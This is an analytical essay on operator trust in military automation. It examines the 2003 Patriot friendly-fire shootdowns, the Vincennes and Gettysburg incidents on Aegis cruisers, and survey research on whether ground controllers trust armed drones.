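In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. In his email he asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was also worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the two incidents were almost bound to happen, not to have them dissected again.

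The team's answer, as Hawley set it out in 2007, begins with the designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without finding out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix this in later software, and operator training did not cover it. Crews went on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile.

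Training made things worse. Crews practised what the official inquiries called "rote drills", much as they practised setting up the equipment, and the Army judged them by how smoothly they went through the routine. It also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley deliberately put little of the blame on the operators, who had done what the Army taught them.

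The Patriot crews were alert and fast. They noticed the track at once but mistakenly believed its label. The project was named for vigilance, but a lapse of vigilance seems a poor description of what went wrong, because it should produce an error of omission, like the grounding of the Royal Majesty. Teaching operators when to doubt a label might have saved the aircraft, but measures to fight boredom would not have saved either one, because a fully alert crew could make the same mistake.

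Hawley says he warned of the problem in 1992, in a paper on automation research and its implications for air defence. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode, without success. After the shootdowns, he says, he gave the paper to the head of the Army inquiry, and one of the investigators told him that it had predicted everything that happened. The public can't check this, because the 1992 version was never published. The version published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites later research, so it had clearly changed. Still, Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, and says it is very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

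### What the Army changed

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and teach operators to query the system and check its labels against other data.

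In 2006 the Army also tested new software and a new fire coordination centre, so that two people in a van would no longer decide whether to shoot. The centre resembled the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where the crew has a different relationship with the automation. Soldiers had completed their training without reaching the required standard, and simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new version. The formal request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

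Eleven years later, Hawley was still finding much the same faults. Courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had become really good at this one. In tests of new software, crews still made the kinds of errors seen in 2003, particularly when events did not go as planned. Because Hawley helped write the recommendations he was judging the Army by, his general opinion of its training is weaker evidence than failures that recurred in tests in front of other evaluators.

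Hawley's sharpest criticism was of "positive human control", the standard that automated air defences had been supposed to meet for about 20 years and a forerunner of the current rules on autonomous weapons. He complained that nobody had ever clearly defined it, and that in practice officials thought "a warm body" at the controls was enough. He and two colleagues had, however, offered a definition in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), which calls control positive when the decision whether to shoot comes from conscious problem-solving rather than simply going along with the machine.

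The 2006 definition is much harder to meet than the test of whether a person could have intervened. Both 2003 crews could have intervened and were formally in control, but they probably didn't meet the 2006 definition. An untrained crew never will, whatever controls it has. The definition's weakness is that it is hard to check whether a crew meets it. Someone would have to feed crews false tracks in exercises and count how many they catch, and before the war Raytheon's trainer could not make the system generate such tracks.

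Hawley also did not want operators to approve everything by hand. If dozens of missiles arrive together, a crew that trusts the automation too little and checks each one will be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, but expected future wars to bring simultaneous missile and air attacks. A crew would then need to trust the computer to handle a missile raid while doubting its label for a single odd track, possibly within the same minute.

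### Ding's rival explanation

Ding thinks the usual accounts start too late, and that the decisive mistakes came years before the war, when the Army bought the software. Under the "waterfall" method of development, officials fix the requirements at the start, the contractor builds to them, and soldiers only try the result near the end. By then, a basic change costs too much. The contractor can deliver software that meets every requirement and still leaves the operator with an impossible job.

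He traces this in Patriot to a modernisation contract that Raytheon won in 1985, and notes that in 1983 government auditors had already found the Army continuing production after tests revealed major problems. His best example is from the 1991 war, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. It failed because its computer lost timing precision when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long. Better-trained, more sceptical operators would not have helped much.

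Ding argues that in the 2003 shootdowns even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He differs from Hawley on this point but agrees with him on much of the rest. Hawley also condemned the Army's way of buying systems and, like Ding, compared it to a waterfall. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's writings and on an interview with him, so the two explanations can't confirm each other.

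The best evidence for deciding between Hawley's and Ding's accounts is the battery that spared the second F/A-18. Its software was no better, and its officers had an order to fire, yet they looked at the flight data and saw that something was wrong. The information needed to overrule the computer was therefore available, at least to a crew with time to use it. This supports Hawley's view that what crews learn matters. Ding's account better fits the battery at the front, which had seconds left before the predicted impact.

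The Tornado shootdown does not fit either account neatly. Operators might have caught the overbroad missile criteria if Raytheon had consulted them early. But the computer would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft had sent an IFF reply, and it sent none because of a fault on the British side, in the aircraft itself. The military had also known for years that IFF was unreliable. In earlier exercises, too many queries had jammed aircraft transponders, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

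That puzzlement casts doubt on the idea that the Army lacked feedback. Tests had exposed the misclassification. In Kuwait, an officer was writing daily reports about the false tracks, and the battalion commander confronted Raytheon's representative. The unit in Jordan had found the problem before they did. Ding can fairly reply that all this came too late for a redesign. But the Army could have warned other crews and pilots without new software, and it failed to do so.

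A proper test would vary the software and the crews' training separately. The 2006 trial changed the software and the command arrangements while the training fell short, so its bad results fit either theory. For now, the evidence supports a modest version of both. The design produced labels that crews should not have trusted, and training determined how many of them a crew would catch when it had time to check.

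### Ukraine in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

Two later incidents have been compared with the 2003 shootdowns. Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot in August 2024 during a large Russian air attack, and Mariana Bezuhla, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, said a Patriot had shot the plane down. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to friendly fire. Reports differ on whether a missile battery or another fighter shot them down.

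Neither case is yet evidence about trust in automation. If a fighter pilot fired in Kuwait, what a Patriot crew believed about its computer is irrelevant. Even if a battery fired in both cases, the operators may have followed a wrong label, overruled a right one, or obeyed an order from somebody who had confused two tracks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the kind of detail the British published about the Tornado, especially what was on the screen, which mode the battery was in and what the crew did in the time they had.

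## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, is a system of radar, computers and missiles that defends a warship and the ships around it. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American jets and hit one. The Navy's own inquiry into the Vincennes doesn't support some writers' view that the machine was right and the crew rejected its output, the reverse of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. That view would make the Vincennes the deadliest known example of undertrust.

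### What Aegis automates

The Aegis radar, SPY-1, finds and follows objects by itself. The computers give each one a track number, work out its course, speed and altitude, and query it by IFF. Their next steps depend on rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that the crew switches on or off. Among the main rules Kahn and colleagues list, some label a track as friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed and IFF reply, and another picks out threats and prompts the crew to fire. Auto-Special fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless somebody stops it. An Aegis crew, like a Patriot crew, can therefore be in the loop or on the loop.

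The main difference from Patriot is that an Aegis ship has a whole watch team in its combat information center, rather than two soldiers in a van. On the Vincennes, the captain and his senior officers faced four large screens that showed tracks as symbols on a map. Sailors at other consoles identified aircraft, issued radio warnings and prepared missiles, and everyone talked over a crowded headset circuit. Only the captain and one other officer could authorise a launch.

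The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to select its track and read the figures on a small console display.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shooting down of the airliner, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had evidence that the Patriot investigators lacked, because the ship's tapes recorded what Aegis tracked and most of the buttons the crew pressed. The tapes did not record what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles.

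Task force orders required ships to treat every track coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and that included the airliner. The sailor in charge of identification then announced that it was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. He had seen a reply in IFF Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner was replying only in Mode III, which any aircraft can use.

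His reading came from a separate IFF panel that picked up replies from a set distance from the ship. He had selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the panel stayed set to the airfield's distance until somebody adjusted it by hand. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far.

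Another sailor then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing and told the captain it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this. But in the last half minute before he decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on track data, began calling out that the aircraft was descending.

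Iran Air Flight 655 never descended, and the Vincennes's missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, seven minutes after takeoff. The captain had decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II, matching an F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | 7,800 feet and descending |
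| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

### Did the crew reject a correct answer?

The tapes show the aircraft climbing but don't show that Aegis identified it as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues write that the system worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft ascending from launch". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew themselves labelled it an F-14. The only automatic identification rule that Fogarty describes as active that day covered objects flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, which no airliner does.

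The computer therefore gave the crew no advice about what the aircraft was. Any case that they trusted Aegis too little has to rest on the altitude, which Aegis had right and the crew's reports had wrong. But Fogarty found nobody who had seen the correct figures and disbelieved them. The sailors who reported a descent believed they were passing on what their displays showed. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have read the true altitude on the console in front of him. He didn't look, because he trusted the people making the reports and, he said, "had no reason to doubt them".

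Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. So the officers relied on the machine too little, although there is no sign that they distrusted it. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and he usually left the small displays to operators better trained to read them. The officer meant to coordinate the ship's air defence could have provided a second check, but the captain had given most of that job to the adviser, who also had to report to headquarters by radio. That left the coordinator working largely as a console operator.

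Investigators and historians disagree about why the crew reported a descent that wasn't happening. A Navy medical team proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which sailors who were sure of an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the petty officer called out the shrinking range and others mistook it for altitude, or that he confused the two figures himself.

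In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, blames a change in track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, but the system then adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, the Sides. Track number 4474 went to an American jet more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, the captain asked about 4474 and was correctly told that the aircraft with that number, now the American jet, was descending at 450 knots.

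Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because, he said, no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't exclude confusion over 4474. His own timeline also shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 when it belonged to the jet, which was flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed the ship later reported for the airliner and well above the airliner's real speed. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up but could be a coincidence, and the jet's recorded altitude of 11,900 feet does not match the 7,800 feet in the ship's report. If Cox is right, the crew accepted correct information about the wrong aircraft, much as the identification supervisor had done with the IFF reply. Both errors would be closer to automation bias than to undertrust.

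The Vincennes case does show some trust in Aegis, mostly among people who weren't on the ship. According to Cox, the captain of the Sides judged from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of radar signals that it was an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that the cruiser's radar gave it a better picture. The 1988 record is less clear. Two men on the Sides thought it was a pilgrim flight, but the officer they say they told did not remember hearing it. The task force commander had no live data of his own when he agreed to the engagement, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the commander's reasons. Both commanders trusted a radar that was accurate, but neither could see that the Vincennes crew's reports no longer matched it.

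The Vincennes might have shot down the airliner even if its crew had believed the displayed altitude. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching a ship in combat and not answering warnings. Crowe was not a detached judge, since he had first told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He also recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the report made little difference.

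Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider an IFF panel that would follow the selected aircraft automatically, and to practise with drones flying like airliners among simulated attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. The display changes would have helped an officer who was too busy to look at a console. Urging the crew to trust Aegis more would have done little, because they thought they were already relying on its data.

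### The Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser commanded the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy investigation at length. The Navy released that investigation a year later with names, punishments and many of the conclusions blacked out.

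The ships had barely trained together either. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. Nobody from the Gettysburg helped plan the strikes on Yemen on 21 December, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

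Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have shown the watch team which aircraft were friendly. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. It had been unreliable for weeks, and that evening it went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, according to Air Force Times. IFF had been failing in several ways, such as showing out-of-date replies or not matching replies to the tracks from other sensors. It wasn't working when the jets came back, but the sailors on duty didn't know that.

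Other sources of information were poor that night. The crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the firing. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty, and the Gettysburg's watch was changing over. The Houthis had hit back sooner than expected, so commanders had sent some of the strike jets to hunt drones instead, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

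At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg's crew fired at two F/A-18s approaching the carrier, mistaking them for cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire in the nearly five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

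### How a known fault stayed hidden

The investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* also reports that they criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's information. The two F/A-18s were labelled "unknown", and the watch team seem to have put too much trust in the lack of a friendly identification, assuming that a friendly jet would have identified itself. The overtrust in the Patriot van in 2003 was different, because the computer there displayed a missile symbol.

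A broken IFF and a working one look the same when no reply arrives, but the silence means something very different. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of every five tracks approaching a carrier is a missile and the other four are friendly jets. A working IFF fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly jets, and missiles never reply. The probability that a silent track is a missile is then

1 / (1 + 4 × 0.02) ≈ 93%.

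If the IFF is down, no jet replies, and the probability is 1 in 5. A crew who don't know about the fault will be almost certain of something that is probably false. They could be right about how reliable the equipment is over a whole year and still trust it too much that night.

Under the rule in the first section, even a 20% chance can justify firing at something that might kill 20 sailors if nobody has time to check. But a crew that knows the IFF is down knows it has to check another way, such as by asking the carrier which jets are still in the air. It has much less reason to ask if it thinks the IFF has already ruled out friendly jets.

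Intermittent faults make this worse. Sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed, but according to TWZ the failures were not properly reported up the chain of command. Someone who takes over a console while the IFF is working cannot tell from the screen that it has failed before. These sailors depended on other people to tell them, whereas bomb-disposal operators usually found out at once when a robot stopped.

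Public accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" and cohesion, and does not mention faulty systems. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the broken IFF a few paragraphs later. The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, lists the "deficient condition" of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the firing. Omitting these faults makes the crew's belief look much less reasonable than it was.

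Investigators still blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Breaking Defense and Task & Purpose, but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. They believed he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency. The vice admiral who signed off on the report wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

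The Navy applied a stricter test in the Gettysburg case than it had in 1988. Fogarty judged the captain of the Vincennes by the information "available to and used by" him, and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators considered the "totality of information available". By that test the Vincennes's captain would have been judged more harshly, because consoles around him showed the airliner's true altitude.

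### Repairs and retraining

The Navy discovered that the IFF software fault extended beyond the Gettysburg and other cruisers. One official told reporters that it was "across the board" and that engineers were still working on fixes. Another put spending on Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown at more than $55 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its development center for surface and mine warfare, and set up an office to incorporate lessons from accidents into training.

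None of these accounts includes a measure of effect, such as how often IFF now fails, how quickly a watch team learns of a failure, or how crews perform in exercises when an instructor switches IFF off without telling them. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong. Better software should reduce faults, but it will not by itself make sailors report the remaining ones to the next watch, and a crew that seldom sees IFF fail may be slower to suspect a failure.

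### Has the Navy guarded against automation bias better than the Army?

Kahn and colleagues published a comparison of Patriot and Aegis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University a month before the Gettysburg fired. They argued that similar machines had ended up in very different organisations. The Army relied more on the system, with guidance to fight in automatic mode and training by rote, while the Navy relied more on people, with several qualified sailors working to identify each track and manuals that warned of faulty equipment. They used the Vincennes to show that a crew taught to be sceptical can still fail under stress, and did not claim that the Navy's approach made it safe.

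The Vincennes is a poor example for that purpose, since nobody aboard seems to have been sceptical of Aegis. It does show that the Navy left identification to people, who misidentified the aircraft.

Another document they cite weakens their case. A 1991 Navy training manual says that IFF may well be malfunctioning and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't respond. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice with a dead IFF would fire on its own jets. The Navy may have dropped the advice long before 2024, but the Gettysburg's crew made the same error.

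Having more people in the room also protects against mistakes less than one might expect. On the Vincennes, three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that all three had reached that conclusion independently. On the Gettysburg, the whole team relied on the same failed IFF. Extra sailors help only if they have a different source of information or take a fresh look at the same one, as the Vincennes officer who suggested a commercial flight did. This matters for the Army too, since the coordination centre it tested in 2006 resembled the one on an Aegis cruiser.

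The Navy's practice may still guard against the error made in 2003, when soldiers fired because a computer had put the wrong label on an aircraft. Neither Aegis case clearly involved that error. On the Vincennes a sailor typed the label, and on the Gettysburg the jets were first labeled "unknown". It isn't clear from the public accounts whether a person or an automatic rule then changed the label to cruise missile. If a rule did, the Gettysburg would look much more like a Patriot battery, and CSET's distinction would be much weaker.

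The Navy's record is hard to compare with that of the Patriot crews, though the raw numbers seem to favour the Navy. Patriot crews wrongly fired on two friendly aircraft in about a month, while the Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's error, the only such shootdown described in these accounts. But an attempted attack is not necessarily an engagement, and the ships did not have 41,000 coalition sorties passing overhead in a month. The Navy also has not said how often another ship nearly fired on a friendly jet while its IFF was down.

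## Ground troops and air support from drones

When American troops need an air strike close to their own positions, a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) on the ground directs it. The controller advises the ground commander on using aircraft, describes the target to the pilot by radio and clears the pilot to attack. Controllers cannot see every target and often depend on joint fires observers (JFOs), who report what they see but aren't certified to clear an attack, as Wilson, Hopson and colleagues note in *JTAC/JFO Team Training Effectiveness in a Simulation-based Environment*. As with Patriot, a mistake can cause friendly fire, which here may kill the people who asked for the strike.

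In the 2010s, the aircraft supporting ground troops was sometimes a Predator or a Reaper, an armed drone whose pilot and sensor operator usually sat at a base in the United States. These drones did not label targets or recommend firing. Unlike the frontline units in Ukraine that fly small drones themselves, the controller on the ground talked to a human crew, whether or not that crew was aboard the aircraft. A controller who preferred a crewed aircraft might therefore have distrusted the drone, the satellite link or the remote crew.

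### What changes for the controller

Macdonald and Schneider, then doctoral students in political science, compared drones with crewed aircraft in *Halting ISIS Advance* (2014). Messages to a drone crew went by satellite and took two seconds longer than a direct radio call, long enough for a running fighter to cover about ten metres. The crew had only one sensor with a narrow "soda straw" view, so the controller had to tell them where to look for anything outside it, whereas a pilot overhead could look out of the cockpit. Jets reached a sudden firefight faster than drones and carried more kinds of weapons. Many crewed aircraft also had guns, which could be fired closer to friendly troops than a drone's most accurate weapon at the same level of risk.

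Drones had advantages too. A fully armed Reaper could stay overhead for 13 or 14 hours, and its crews could change shifts every three or four hours. Macdonald and Schneider considered drones and manned aircraft equally accurate, because their bombs and missiles used the same laser and GPS guidance.

### What the controllers preferred

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed JTACs and JFOs from all the services. They have reported the total both as about 450 people and as about 500 surveys and interviews. To find participants, they visited bases across the country and contacted veterans' groups, controllers' social media sites and air force commanders (Schneider and Macdonald 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*). Like Carpenter, they also found participants through other participants (a snowball sample), so nobody can say how well the group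 represented controllers in general.

Macdonald and Schneider asked respondents to choose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, the ground troops, the mission and civilians. They first published the results in a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article about why troops don't trust drones, and later in an academic paper, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

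Two figures in the 2017 article caused most of the argument. When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft (quoted in Askonas and Howard, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, 2018), even though a drone would have spared the aircrew that danger. When the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft, according to the passage quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018).

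Many controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of a pilot with "skin in the game" who flew low enough to be in danger. Some pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops. In an op-ed in MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014), the writers valued the drone teams they had worked with, but "never once prayed that they be brave". In a 2017 slide presentation, Gillis, a Marine sergeant, listed "shared suffering" as a source of trust, but also said that a soldier can "absolutely" trust a machine and gave GPS as the example.

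Respondents also named a preferred aircraft more than 100 times, although the survey hadn't asked them to. The A-10, a slow, heavily armed jet built to support ground troops, accounted for 48% of these mentions, the F-16 for 9% and the F-15 for 1%. Controllers worried that pilots of the faster jets trained for too many other missions, and one told Schneider and Macdonald that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform." Some of the apparent distrust of drones may therefore have been a preference for pilots who specialised in supporting ground troops.

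### Confidence and trust

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence in a drone from trust in it. Confidence is the belief that the drone can do a job effectively, and trust is the willingness to use it for that job. A controller might believe that a Reaper crew would probably hit the right building and still be unwilling to risk a platoon's lives on it. Macdonald and Schneider could not find how much confidence is needed to produce trust, and thought this might be because confidence in drones was not yet high enough.

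Their scenarios didn't measure either attitude directly, though. Respondents said which aircraft they preferred, and someone who prefers a jet may still be willing to use a drone. A large majority for crewed aircraft doesn't imply a large difference in confidence either. If every controller thought a jet would succeed 96 times in 100 and a drone 95 times, all of them could sensibly choose the jet and still readily use a drone if no jet was available.

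### Did experience or contact change preferences?

Unfamiliarity does not clearly explain why controllers were wary of drones. Macdonald and Schneider found no statistically significant link between controllers' preferences and having served in Iraq or Afghanistan, or having controlled an armed drone in combat. On average, respondents had worked with drones in 20% of their controls (the occasions when they directed an aircraft). Those above the average preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = .308).

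Contact with the crew seemed to matter a little more. Controllers had met the crew in person before 12% of their controls with crewed aircraft and 6% of those with drones, and had spoken with them by phone before 30% and 13%, respectively. Preferring drones and having no preference were each about twice as common among respondents with more contact than average with drone crews, but this difference was not significant either (p = .1146). Most controllers had not met the pilots of crewed aircraft, so personal acquaintance probably explains little of the overall preference.

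A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor being tested had no effect. The p-value was about 11% for contact and about 31% for experience. Researchers usually want it to be below 5%.

Missing that threshold doesn't show that contact has no effect, because even a survey of 450 can miss a useful improvement when so few people prefer drones. If 5 of 50 controllers with a lot of contact preferred drones, compared with 20 of the other 400, the share would be twice as high (10% against 5%). But the p-value would be about .15, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 14 higher.

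The p-value of .1146 also falls well short of proof. Macdonald and Schneider describe at least four comparisons. If none of the factors mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be nearly a 40% chance that at least one of four p-values would be that low. Even a clear link would not show what caused it, because controllers who already liked drones may have phoned their crews more often. Macdonald and Schneider suggested that the results pointed to procedures that could solve part of the trust problem. That idea is reasonable to test, but their data don't establish it.

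The sample also adds uncertainty, since p-values assume that respondents were randomly selected. Anderson and colleagues, nine writers including experienced drone pilots, objected to the snowball sampling and to the inclusion of observers, who cannot clear an attack. They also noted that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favour crewed aircraft over drones. Macdonald and Schneider had avoided surveying pilots for that reason. The critics recommended a logistic regression, which could separate the effects of factors such as experience and branch of service but could not make an unrepresentative sample representative.

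### The people behind the drone

Askonas and Howard objected that the survey treated drones as machines and jets as people, although both have human pilots. Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft as a controller in Iraq. In both writers' experience, controllers who worked with drone crews came to trust them and judged them by how well they did the job. Askonas and Howard thought most respondents were simply unfamiliar with armed drones, which were scarce outside special operations before about 2010. They recommended giving controllers more training with drones.

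The Air Force was already making a similar case. Barclay's *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives* quotes a sensor operator who said her heart skipped when she heard a controller under fire, and a controller who felt safer with drones overhead. The article came from a drone unit's public affairs office, so it shows that such views existed but not how common they were.

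Macdonald and Schneider replied that they did not doubt the crews' commitment. They had studied what controllers believed and why, not whether those beliefs were correct. They also pointed to their tests of experience, which are too weak to confirm or rule out unfamiliarity as the cause.

Askonas and Howard's other argument was about safety. They knew of one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had hit American troops, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They admitted that the comparison was inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. If, for example, crewed aircraft released 90% of the weapons and caused 30 incidents, drones that were equally dangerous per weapon would be expected to cause about three, but would cause one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The record gives no sign that drones were more dangerous, but it's weak evidence that they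 were safer.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, accepted more of the controllers' criticisms in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018). He agreed that the soda-straw view was a real handicap and that there was no easy way to send a remote pilot enough data to match the view from a cockpit. But he thought that better drones could solve many of the problems and that troops would learn to trust them. Macdonald and Schneider had written in 2017 that better drones would not solve the trust problem, but by early 2018 they were listing better sensors, drone pilots based closer to the fighting and more joint training as possible solutions. The remaining disagreement is about whether troops would still want a pilot who shared their danger if a drone performed equally well, and neither side had data on that.

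### Did Raqqa disprove the trust gap?

Anderson and colleagues argued from combat evidence that controllers clearly trusted drones, if trust means willingness to use them. They cited a unit commander who described endless demand for Predators and Reapers while allied forces were retaking the Syrian city of Raqqa from ISIS. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of those forces. In Manbij, Syria, drones carried out about 40% of coalition strikes.

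These figures are good evidence that troops will use drones in close fighting. They don't show which aircraft the controllers would have chosen if both types had been available and suitable. Use also depends on which aircraft are overhead and what weapons they carry. Anderson and colleagues say that the Reaper's small missiles and long endurance suited city fighting, so its growing use could reflect where the war was being fought. Allied forces were doing much of the fighting in Raqqa, so the strikes there are weak evidence of what American controllers want when their own unit is under fire.

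Overall strike figures don't show whether ground troops trust drones less than jets. According to Anderson and colleagues, drones carried out about 7% of the Air Force's strikes in the region in 2015 and 9% in 2016. They also had a part in 81% of strikes, but that includes finding targets for other aircraft, which requires less trust than letting a drone fire near one's own troops. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) cites data showing that British Reapers made a strike in about 16% of their missions over Iraq and Syria, compared with over 40% for British jets. The gap may reflect the work drones were given rather than distrust, since commanders most often requested them for surveillance. A fair test would need records of occasions when a controller had both a drone and a jet overhead with suitable weapons and chose between them.

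Both sides could be right, but about different years. The survey ended in early 2015, before most of the campaign against ISIS, and Macdonald and Schneider called it a "snapshot". Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat it with controllers who train other controllers, if the questionnaire proved suitable, but no repeat seems to have been published.

Later surveys have asked about different machines. In 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers, and then nearly 500 cadets, about hypothetical AI-enabled weapons (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute). His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) covers trust in AI for strategic decisions. Neither work can show whether controllers have changed their minds about a Reaper with a human pilot.

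### Was the preference undertrust?

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, describes a trust gap as people not trusting a machine to do a person's work even if it does the work better. It calls the evidence for such a gap in the case of drones "contested". A study could establish the gap only by showing that drones performed at least as well as crewed aircraft, and Macdonald and Schneider did not measure performance.

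There were good reasons to prefer a crewed aircraft in 2014. Anderson and colleagues, who defend drones, cite Air Force data showing that since 2001 Predators had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighters. A controller with the enemy close by could reasonably have wanted an A-10 pilot, who had a wide view, a gun and practice in that situation.

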